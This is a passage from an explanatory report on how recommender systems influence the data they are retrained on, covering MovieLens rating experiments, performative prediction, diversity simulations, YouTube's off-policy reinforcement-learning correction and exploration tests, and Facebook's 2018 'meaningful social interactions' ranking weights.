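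Timestamps are more useful for studying a different influence, on the order in which people enter their ratings. *Sequential* recommenders predict which film a person will rate next from the films they have just rated, and they do well on MovieLens data. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) investigated why. The researchers hid ratings from different stages of each user's history, and predictions worsened most when the hidden ratings were the ones closest to the rating being predicted. They also shuffled the order of the ratings. They concluded that these recommenders succeed mainly because the way the site collects ratings creates a dependence between one rating and the next.

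A program that predicts a user's next rating on MovieLens is thus partly predicting which film the site will show them. This undercuts the claim that the data are too coarse to detect the site's influence, at least on the order of ratings. It does not show that MovieLens changed anyone's taste or led anyone to watch a film.

GroupLens also collects more detailed data than it publishes. The logs that Ekstrand and colleagues used include page views, switches between models and actions on individual films, though the paper does not mention a record of which films each page displayed. Because GroupLens had assigned the starting models at random, it could have compared what the three groups went on to rate. Outside causes affect all three groups alike, so any systematic difference would have pointed to the recommender. Ekstrand and colleagues studied which model people preferred, and for their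 accuracy tests they discarded every rating users entered after joining the experiment. Other experiments on MovieLens users have tested the site's influence more directly. Gilbert and colleagues give no evidence that outside causes explain most of the change in what MovieLens users rate, though such causes may still explain most of the change in what those users like.

### The datasets and the report since 2015

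The last changelog entry, v4.1, dates the release of the MovieLens 20M dataset to March 2015, but *New MovieLens Datasets Released* (Harper, 2015) announced it on 6 April. The changelog seems to have used the month the data end as the release date. Its entries for the three earlier datasets show the same pattern, so those dates may be early too. The changelog also has two of the datasets starting in January 1995, over two and a half years before the site opened. The earliest ratings therefore can't all have been entered on MovieLens at the recorded times, and the changelog doesn't explain where they came from.

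The published datasets also leave people out, although Gilbert and colleagues describe the releases only as an anonymised subset. *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* includes Konstan's 2019 explanation for some of the omissions, which was that GroupLens did not want users who had never got past the start-up stage into normal rating. Excluding them makes sense for testing recommenders on people with a rating history. But it removes many of the newcomers who gave up during sign-up, and a researcher would need their data to find out what effect the 15-film rule had.

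GroupLens built the first version of MovieLens on the EachMovie ratings, one of its original training sets, and later discarded them. HP, which by then held the ratings, withdrew them in October 2004, and privacy concerns have kept them offline since. As a result, outsiders cannot rebuild the recommender that chose the first films MovieLens users saw.

GroupLens has continued to release data, and researchers were still recruiting MovieLens users for studies in the 2020s. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) builds on a newer dataset and addresses a bias in testing recommenders on held-back ratings, which cover only films that people had already come across on MovieLens. The study instead measured whether users were interested in watching the films that recommenders proposed. A recommender that lists the most popular films ranked in the middle on the held-back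 ratings but near the bottom on interest in watching.

This suggests that old ratings make popular films look like better recommendations than they are, though it doesn't test MovieLens's formula, because that formula gives popularity only a tenth of the weight. A team that used old ratings to set popularity's weight could easily set it too high, which would then bring popular films still more ratings.

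Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the Reward Report would change with every major update to the site, and their changelog includes an entry even for the release of a dataset. But the published version stops at March 2015, seven years before they first released it, and the 2023 revision of their paper did not extend it. MovieLens's operators had no obligation to maintain a report that others had written. The report does not establish whether the 2014 formula was still in use when users entered ratings after March 2015.

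## Experiments on whether recommendations change ratings and choices

A site's stored ratings reflect both the site's own influence and everything else that affects what people watch and how they rate it. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* traces this concern to a 1994 paper by Resnick and colleagues. Researchers can separate the site's influence from the other factors by varying what the site displays and comparing the results, as GroupLens did on MovieLens in a study published in 2003.

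### Altered predictions on MovieLens

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on the site's users. In the first, users re-rated films while the site displayed some "predictions" that the researchers had deliberately made different from the users' earlier ratings. In the second, users rated films they had not rated before. Some saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, and a control group saw the real ones. The third compared three rating scales.

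People do not always give a film the same rating twice, even when nobody interferes. In *Explanations and Interface Variations*, lecture slides on the experiments, Sami (2009) reports that about 60% of re-ratings matched the original, and more did when users saw an accurate prediction. According to a press account, Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, new ratings tended to move towards the altered prediction, and some users switched between negative and positive ratings. Forgetfulness alone would not explain why the changes tended to follow the altered predictions. In the second experiment, users again rated towards the displayed number, whether or not the researchers had altered it.

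GroupLens had demonstrated anchoring on MovieLens eleven years before it began displaying predictions on the stars that visitors click. The effect may not be the same size in the later design as it was in 2003, but even a small effect matters. Suppose a visitor would give a film three stars, but the site predicts four and the visitor enters 3.25 (on a scale that allows it). The measured error is then 0.75 stars instead of 1, and the next model trains on the inflated rating.

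People who re-rate an old film may be unsure what they thought of it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reduced that problem in the laboratory by asking people to rate television programmes straight after watching them, and the ratings still followed the recommendations. Careless rating would not easily explain the result of a later study of song purchases, in which each extra star of recommendation raised the price people were willing to pay by 10 to 15%, according to the Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school.

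Users in Cosley's study were less satisfied when the predictions were inaccurate, so the risk of losing users' trust puts some limit on how far a site can manipulate ratings by inflating its predictions.

### What people go on to watch

A displayed prediction might change the rating someone enters without changing which films they choose. Aridor and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested the effect on choice by randomising which films MovieLens recommended to each user. They also asked users what they expected of films they had not yet seen. A recommendation can bring a film to someone's attention (exposure) or persuade them that they would like it (information). Recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure could explain, and they changed what users expected of the films.

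This is much better evidence that MovieLens affects what its users watch than the stored ratings are. It doesn't show how large the site's influence is compared with that of cinemas, friends and television. MovieLens does not stream films, so the researchers had to rely on what users reported watching.

GroupLens has since released data from a similar survey. From March 2023 to May 2024, a row on the MovieLens homepage asked members about particular films. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) uses the answers to show that members forecast their own ratings better than the recommender did. In the earlier experiment, members could not see the predicted rating while they answered. They could see it elsewhere on the site, but if that drew their later ratings towards the prediction, it would have favoured the recommender. Anchoring is therefore not so strong that ratings just repeat the predictions.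 The release also includes every prompt and answer, with the recommender's prediction at the time, so it serves as a small exposure log for one row of one page.

The best-known study of whether MovieLens narrows people's viewing is *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2014). It used the site's historical data, rather than a randomised experiment, to compare users who took recommendations with users who ignored them. Nguyen and colleagues measured the similarity between films using the tag genome, which scores every film on how well each of many descriptive tags fits it, and compared each group's films at the start and the end of its rating history. The recommended films became slightly more alike over time, but users who took recommendations narrowed their viewing less than users who ignored them.

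Later writers cite the study for opposite conclusions. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, cite it for the claim that standard recommenders pigeonhole people. The research group's own blog post is titled *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*. Each draws on half of the result, and the blog title slightly overstates its half, because narrowing less is not the same as broadening. The comparison also can't establish that recommendations caused the difference, because users chose whether to follow them, and people who try unfamiliar suggestions may have had wider tastes to begin with.

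### Where repeated retraining settles

None of these experiments followed a model through many rounds of retraining on the responses it had influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse that process mathematically. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that people produce while the model is in use. The loss $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

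$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Engineers who retrain a model do something different. They choose the new parameters that best fit the data produced under the old ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that result from deploying it gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining can lead to a stable model but need not find an optimal one, because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the new model will change them.

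Suppose a site predicts the share of visitors who will click on a film, and displays the film more prominently when the prediction is higher. The click rate is 0.4 + 0.5 × the prediction. If the first prediction is 0, 40% of visitors click, and the engineers retrain the model to predict 0.4. The extra prominence raises the click rate to 0.6, so the next prediction is 0.6, followed by 0.7 and 0.75. Each round halves the distance to 0.8, where the prediction equals the click rate.

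When the model predicts a click rate of 0.8, it looks perfectly calibrated, and further retraining doesn't change the prediction. But only 40% of visitors would click without the model's influence. An engineer who somehow knew this and set the prediction to 0.4 would see a click rate of 0.6 and conclude that the model was wrong.

The stable model is not optimal. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none), the performative risk is 0.4 − 0.3 × the prediction, so it falls as the prediction rises.

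| Prediction | Click rate it produces | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, interest without influence | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.8, stable | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1.0, optimal | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The model with the lowest prediction error predicts that everyone will click. This prediction is slightly wrong, but it pushes the click rate to 90%, and near-unanimous behaviour is easier to predict than divided behaviour. A model can therefore predict better by making people more uniform. Ordinary retraining stops at 0.8 because it does not account for the model's effect on behaviour.

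Retraining does not always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when $\varepsilon < m/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\beta$ is how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and $m$ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. In the example, $m/\beta$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If visitors instead avoided whatever the site promoted, so that the click rate was 1 − the prediction, $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the predictions could alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the model has little influence on the data.

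Once the site has settled, the prediction and the click rate are both 0.8, as they would be for a film that 80% of visitors wanted to see anyway. The owner can tell these cases apart using the earlier versions, in which predictions of 0 and 0.4 produced click rates of 0.4 and 0.6. Those figures show both the starting interest and how strongly the predictions influenced clicks. This works only if the owner kept the old predictions and nothing else changed in the meantime. Otherwise, the owner would have to vary the film's prominence at random, much as Cosley and colleagues varied the predictions.

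### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Two simulations, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) and the 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues, follow repeated retraining over two years. They come from largely the same team and use similar methods.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,191 Amazon customers and 1,561 product categories | 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items; 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists |
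| Monthly retraining | On the latest four months | On all data so far; after a year, on the latest twelve months plus the initial data |
| Recommenders | Seven, including a plain list of bestsellers | Eight, including two that also use details such as age |
| Runs per setting | Three | Five |

Both simulations start with six months of real records, which the researchers use to fit and test the recommenders, and then run for 24 months in daily steps. Each day, the people who were active in the real data become active in the simulation and choose as many items as they really did. The adoption rate sets how often they follow the recommender. When they follow it, they pick from a list of 20 items, and higher-scoring items are more likely to be chosen. Otherwise, they choose from a pool made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have consumed most and 20% items new to them.

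The researchers measure variety with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. A person's coefficient is 0 when their purchases are spread evenly over the items they have bought, and it rises as a few items dominate. Individual diversity is high when the average of these coefficients is low. To measure collective diversity, the researchers calculate one coefficient from everyone's purchases together.

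In the 2025 simulation, the average individual coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, as the adoption rate rose from zero to one. This means that people spread their purchases more evenly when they followed recommendations. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the decrease. Collective diversity fell under most recommenders, by as much as 28%, but under NeuMF, a neural network that was also the most accurate model, it was about the same whether everyone or nobody followed the recommendations.

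The 2026 results depended more on the kind of data. For Amazon customers, individual diversity changed only slightly with the adoption rate, while the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95 under one recommender, SpectralCF. For Last.fm listeners, individual diversity rose sharply with adoption and collective diversity changed little. Under SpectralCF, however, the rise in individual diversity came mostly from listeners dividing their time more evenly among artists they already knew, not from discovering music.

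### Why the two kinds of diversity can move apart

Suppose three shoppers each buy six drinks, and a recommender then starts to promote coffee.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 5 coffee, 1 tea | 5 coffee, 1 tea |
| Second shopper | 5 tea, 1 cocoa | 3 tea, 1 cocoa, 2 coffee |
| Third shopper | 5 cocoa, 1 coffee | 3 cocoa, 3 coffee |
| Total | 6 coffee, 6 tea, 6 cocoa | 10 coffee, 4 tea, 4 cocoa |

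The second and third shoppers now have more varied baskets, and the average individual coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.19. Before the promotion, the shoppers favoured different products, so their combined purchases were evenly spread. But their new purchases are all of the same product, so the collective coefficient rises from 0 to 0.22.

The overall distribution of opinions can also stay the same when everyone in a population changes their opinion, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes. This would happen if two equal camps swapped sides. The distribution of MovieLens ratings stayed steady over 17 years, but the way individual users rated could still have changed a lot.

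### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

The simulated people have almost no personal taste. When they choose alone, their preference for an item depends on its popularity, random noise and a bonus for rare items. The formula also includes the person's average number of interactions, but this is the same for every item and cancels out in comparisons. Individual taste enters only through the 40% of the pool that comes from past consumption. At an adoption rate of one, a simulated person must always take something from the recommendation list, whereas a real shopper can keep ignoring recommendations for things they dislike.

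This matters most for the decline in individual diversity over time that Barlacchi and colleagues report at every adoption rate. The rates they simulated include zero, at which nobody follows recommendations, so some of the decline must come from the assumed habits or from the measure itself. For example, someone who buys coffee every week and batteries once a year, in December, has only coffee in their history in June, and their coefficient is 0. By the end of the year, their history contains 52 coffees and one pack of batteries, and the coefficient is 0.48. By this measure they have become much less diverse, although their habits have not changed and they have bought one more kind of product. If the researchers calculated the monthly figures from each person's whole history, as their definition suggests, part of the decline could arise in this way.

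The simulations are better evidence about the recommenders. In a test before the 2026 simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations to Amazon customers covered less than 2% of the items, DCN-V2's about 4% and BPR's about 7%, while those of the other five models covered between 39% and 71%. As adoption rose, purchases became most concentrated under the three models with the lowest coverage. This result depends little on human psychology, because people who buy from a list can't buy items that aren't on it. It also suggests that an owner could spot much of the risk of concentration before launch by counting how many different items the system recommends.

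Experiments with real customers give the simulation mixed support. The 2025 study cites a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2018) on a shopping site, where recommendations increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity, as in the simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work on the music service Spotify, including a field experiment by Holtz and colleagues (2020), in which individual diversity fell. The results may differ because shopping differs from listening, or because the recommenders differ. But in the Last.fm simulation, individual diversity was higher at higher adoption rates, contrary to the Spotify finding.

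Even the two simulations differ on how much recommendations diversify an Amazon customer's purchases. The researchers changed the retraining window, the selection of customers and some of the recommenders from one simulation to the other, so the cause of the difference is unclear. In the 2025 study, the researchers say they expect the frequency of retraining to affect the results, but they retrained every month in both studies. The "no recommender" baseline is also uncertain, because the researchers fitted it to purchases by real Amazon customers, who had been seeing Amazon's recommendations.

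## YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender and the logs it depends on

Engineers who retrain a recommender on its own logs can correct for some of its past choices if they know how likely it was to display each item. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google built such a correction into YouTube. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as the clearest public case of a formal reinforcement-learning result being used in a large commercial recommender.

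The system is one of many candidate generators, programs that each select a short list of videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate ranking model scores the videos from all the lists and fills the homepage or the panel beside the current video.

The state is a list of numbers summarising the user's history. A neural network updates it after each event, using details such as the device and the time. An action is the choice of a video, and the policy gives every video a probability. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of a choice according to the reward that followed it.

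A video that the user doesn't click gets a reward of zero. For clicked videos, the reward reflects "different user activities", but Chen and colleagues give no formula. The system adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, with a discount factor whose value they also omit. They describe the aim as long-term satisfaction, but this window is shorter than a day. If a run of videos keeps someone up until 3 a.m. and they quit YouTube a week later, the viewing still counts towards the total reward, while the quitting falls outside the window.

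A Go program can test a new policy by playing itself millions of times, but YouTube can measure the reward for recommending a video only by showing it to a real person, so its engineers train on logs. The logs mix data from different policies, both earlier versions of the same generator and other generators that choose videos in very different ways.

Chen and colleagues simulated training with and without a correction for how often the old policy chose each item. They gave ten items rewards from 1 to 10 and had the old policy choose the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2%. Without the correction, the new policy learns to choose each item with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. By that rule, it would choose the best and worst items 4.5% of the time each, and the two middle items 13.6% each. With the correction, the new policy learned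 to choose the best item.

### The importance weight

Let $\beta(a)$ be the probability that the old policy displays item $a$, $\pi(a)$ the probability under the new policy, and $r(a)$ the item's average reward. The new policy's expected reward is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a \beta(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\, r(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's displays, with each reward multiplied by the *importance weight* $\pi(a)/\beta(a)$. This gives more weight to displays that the new policy would make more often than the old one did.

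Suppose a log contains 1,000 displays of two items, and the engineers want to know how a policy that shows each item half the time would have performed.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks | 80 | 40 |
| Old probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Weighted clicks | 50 | 100 |

The raw click rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The corrected estimate is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, which is also the average of A's 10% and B's 20%. Chen and colleagues apply the same weight to each training update.

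For a sequence of recommendations, the exact weight also includes a ratio for every later choice and another for how often each policy brings users into the current state. Multiplying these ratios can make the weight very large. Twenty ratios of 1.5, for example, multiply to more than 3,300. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current choice, which makes training steadier but slightly biased. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) kept several ratios when training on music-streaming logs and got higher estimated rewards than with one. They evaluated this offline, without live listeners.

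### Estimating probabilities that nobody logged

A full exposure log would include the probability, at the time, that each displayed item would be shown, but Chen and colleagues could not record one. They did not control many of the generators. Others always made the same choice in the same situation, so their logged probabilities would have been 0 or 1, and Chen and colleagues did not consider using those values the most effective way to use the data.

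Instead, they added a second output to the neural network and trained it to predict which video the mixture would choose for a user in a given state. If one generator always picks A for such users and another always picks B, this output learns how often each video appears. If a single generator picked A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the output also treats those picks as random choices between the two.

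Errors in these estimates carry over into the weights. If the engineers in the example put B's old probability at 0.25 instead of 0.2, the weights become 0.67 and 2, and the corrected click rate falls from 15% to 13.3%. The estimates would also be of limited use for investigating a particular recommendation later, because they describe the whole mixture and don't identify the generator responsible. To identify it, investigators would need a log of each generator's version and nominations, the ranking model's scores and the final positions.

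Even with exact probabilities, the estimate is noisy when the weights are large. Suppose the old policy had shown B only twice in 1,000 times. Each showing of B would have a weight of 250, so a single click on B would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. The estimate would be about 5%, 30% or 55% if B got zero, one or two clicks, although the true figure is still 15%.

YouTube's engineers therefore cap the weights at about 20. In the example, the three possible estimates become 5%, 7% and 9%, which vary much less but are all too low. The cap makes the system underestimate videos that the old policies rarely displayed, which are the ones the correction was meant to help.

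### Filling a page instead of a single slot

The basic correction trains the policy to find the single best video, but YouTube recommends many at a time. Chen and colleagues simulated two good items, with rewards of 10 and 9, and eight poor ones, each with a reward of 1. The policy put almost all its probability on the first item, and its probabilities did not reflect how much better the second was than the other eight.

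Their top-K correction instead considers the chance that a video appears anywhere among $K$ draws, which is $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Differentiating this gives an extra multiplier for each update:

$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 16$, the multiplier is nearly 16 for a video whose probability is close to zero. At a probability of 10%, the video has an 81% chance of appearing and the multiplier falls to 3.3. At 30%, the multiplier is below 0.1, so training almost stops promoting the video and leaves room for others. The derivation assumes that a user engages with at most one video per page and that a video's reward doesn't depend on its neighbours. The second assumption can fail, as when two nearly identical clips appear side by side.

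### Results on live users

Chen and colleagues tested each change on a small share of YouTube's users, mainly by comparing how long people spent watching.

| Change | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing recommendations at random from the policy | Always choosing the most probable videos | No significant change in viewing time |
| Also training on those random draws | Neither drawing at random nor training on such data | Viewing time +0.07% |
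| Importance weight | No weight | No significant change in viewing time; videos viewed +0.53% |
| Top-K correction with K = 16 | Importance weight alone | Viewing time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |
| Cap of about 148 | Cap of about 20 | Viewing time −0.52% |

The importance weight nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's favourites. In later tests, viewing time fell by 0.66% with $K$ set to 1 and by 0.35% with $K$ set to 2, but rose by 0.15% with $K$ set to 8.

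The gains can't be added together, because each launch changed the system that supplied data for the next experiment. The test groups were so small that the new models learned almost entirely from videos the old ones had recommended. The experiments therefore don't show how a model performs once most of its data come from its own recommendations.

The choice of metric affects how good the results look. Chen and colleagues used viewing time as their main measure, but they took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign of greater enjoyment. When the number of videos viewed fell in the next experiment, they judged the result by viewing time.

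### What the weights cannot repair

If the old policy never displayed an item, the log has no data on that item to reweight. Suppose the engineers add item C to the example and ask about a policy that shows all three items equally often. The weighted clicks from A and B come to 100 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 10%, which is correct only if nobody would click on C. The true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 43%. This problem is easy to overlook at YouTube because the second output gives every video an estimated probability above zero, even if the video was never displayed.

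The weights correct for how often the system displayed an item, but not for changes in click rates since the log was made. If A's click rate is still 10% but B's has fallen from 20% to 5%, a policy that shows A and B equally would now get a 7.5% click rate, yet the estimate would still be 15%. YouTube limits this problem by training on new events within 24 hours.

Fresh data help less with changes that the new policy would itself cause, which are the subject of performative prediction. For example, a policy that gradually drew viewers towards horror films would serve more horror fans than the log contains. The exact weight includes a factor that corrects for this difference, but Chen and colleagues drop it to reduce noise.

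### Random exploration

Engineers remedy missing data by showing some items whose reward is uncertain, which they call *exploration*. Chen and colleagues rejected the simplest method, an occasional pick from the whole catalogue, because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Their system retrieves a list of the most probable videos, always returns the top few and draws the rest at random from the others on that list. This did not measurably reduce viewing time, but the system still collects no data on videos that never make the list.

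More exploration usually reduces engagement somewhat at first, and an ordinary experiment on users can miss the benefit, because when one group's clicks reveal a good new video, the recommender shows it to the comparison group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem on a large, unnamed short-video platform by dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group saw only its own share of the videos, and one group had slots reserved for new and little-watched ones.

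Videos left the reserved slots once they had enough positive responses and then competed normally. In the exploration group, 119% more videos went on to get 100 further positive responses within a week, and 54% more got 10 million within three months. The gap in early successes widened over time because creators in that group made more videos that attracted an audience. The recommender's exploration caused this response from creators, which an experiment that divided only the users would not have detected.

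The evidence that viewers benefit is less direct. When Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. But randomly hidden videos may be more or less valuable than those that exploration finds.

Pinterest decided against dividing its catalogue in this way, partly because a smaller catalogue would give users worse recommendations. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which one group of users sees nothing newer than the start of the experiment. To keep the catalogues the same size, the engineers remove an equal amount of content at random from the comparison group's catalogue. They report that later gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. Because this comparison takes so long, they test everyday changes with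 a quicker proxy, which is engagement with content that has not yet had enough exposure.

### Holdout groups

Pinterest's group without new content is a *holdout group*, users whom a company keeps on an older version of a system, or without some feature, for months or years. YouTube used one after it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the holdout group's by three months. A company that decided after two weeks would probably have rejected the change.

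Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from 15 platforms, cite a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments in which two-week results would have led to the same decision as two-month results 95% of the time. Two months is still a short time for tastes to change. Companies also usually end experiments with very large effects early, so few of those have long-term results.

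Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version, and users in the holdout group miss improvements. The results also become harder to interpret as the main system changes. A recommender changes with its training data even when nobody edits the code, so after a year the comparison measures the effect of a sequence of changes. Without a changelog, the company can't tell what those changes were.

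Holding out a group of viewers also shows little about how ranking affects creators. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users on the ranked feed. But both groups read posts by people who were responding to the ranked feed.

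### Long-term objectives since 2024

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things a platform may mean by its objective: a company-wide goal such as daily active users, a comparison with a holdout group over 6 to 12 months, the metrics that decide a launch after a week or two, and the terms in the ranking formula. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

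YouTube has since applied reinforcement learning to the final ranking as well. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as users' satisfaction with what they watch, "similar to" a measure in a 2021 paper. The system occasionally moves a random candidate to the top, and engineers use those cases to check new models. It trains on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, where the model being trained also makes the recommendations, which reduces the need for importance weights.

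The system subtracts the reward that would follow if the user left the page without clicking, since they might return through search or the homepage. When the engineers removed this term, the satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46%. Anyone documenting the objective therefore has to specify which parts of the platform it covers.

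*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube candidate generator built on Google's Gemini language model. YouTube trains it to predict the videos that users clicked, using a "handcrafted reward signal" to decide how much each click counts. The paper doesn't give the formula for that signal. The training formula contains no importance weight, so the generator could in principle favour whatever earlier systems displayed, as in the simulation with ten items. But it recommended 2.6 times as many different long videos as the best existing generator, and 13 times as many different Shorts, YouTube's short clips.

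For long videos, the new generator's recommendations got 42% more clicks per display, but people watched each video for 28% less time, so the minutes watched per display barely changed. People also watched a larger fraction of each video, so the new generator looks much better if the objective is clicks or completion than if it is minutes. Mostly small gains followed when YouTube added the generator's nominations to the live system. For example, satisfaction rose by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

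Other services also use proxies for long-term outcomes, because return visits are infrequent, come late and depend only partly on any one recommendation (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). In *GenRec* (2026), Netflix weights its recommender's training examples by how strongly each kind of engagement has been associated with long-term outcomes. Its engineers find this easier to maintain than full reinforcement learning. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify forecasts whether a listener will form a lasting habit with a particular item.

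These proxies depend on patterns in past data that may disappear once a company optimises the proxies. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example. A company might find that people who are active 7 days after a change tend to be active at 60 days, and then raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every 7 days.

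## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed ranking

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised list of posts people see when they open the app. The posts come from friends, groups, publishers and political parties. Anyone who posts for a living can see which posts do well and make more like them. On 11 January 2018, the company (renamed Meta in 2021) announced that it would rank the feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

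Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with one another. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, according to the full text in *Facebook Now Prioritizing Friends’ Posts Over News Items* (Preimesberger, 2018). Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook, which already counted reactions, comments and shares, would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends. Publishers whose posts drew little reaction could expect to lose the most readers.

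Neither man gave any numbers. The weights became public in autumn 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, passed internal documents to the press, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What the formula counted

The documents describe a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, from a 2020 memo, that Facebook's teams studied the decline but never established its cause.

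Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more the people who wrote them would go on to post. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, which may differ from what readers value. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the values for the first half of 2018:

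| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, where they list one kind at 5 points and another at 30.

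Staff used the points to measure success by counting the interactions that took place. To rank a post, however, the system needed a score before anyone had responded, so it used predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* pieces the formula together from the leaks and Facebook's public descriptions. In simplified notation, the score of post $i$ for user $u$ is

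$$a_{ui} \sum_k w_k\, P_k(u,i)$$

where $P_k$ is the predicted probability of interaction $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $a_{ui}$ reflects how close the user is to the person who posted.

Suppose one friend posts a holiday photo and another, equally close, reshares an article attacking a political party.

| | Holiday photo | Political article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a reaction emoji | 4% | 6% |
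| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 4% |
| Score if every interaction counts once | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Score with the 2018 weights | 0.70 | 1.54 |

The article ranks above the photo under the 2018 weights, but it would rank below the photo if every interaction counted once. Comments supply 1.20 of the article's 1.54 points, although 96% of the people who see it would not comment. If a stranger had posted the article, the relationship factor of 0.3 would cut its score to 0.46, back below the photo's. A preference for friends therefore did little to hold back divisive articles that friends shared.

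### How publishers and parties responded

Many publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned. Breitbart's traffic fell by 46% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, and BuzzFeed's by 13%. Facebook's tests that August showed the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But a November 2019 review that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. The two accounts may be based on different measures of time.

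The effects also varied by country. By April 2018, staff had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but a Facebook researcher found a related pattern in November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

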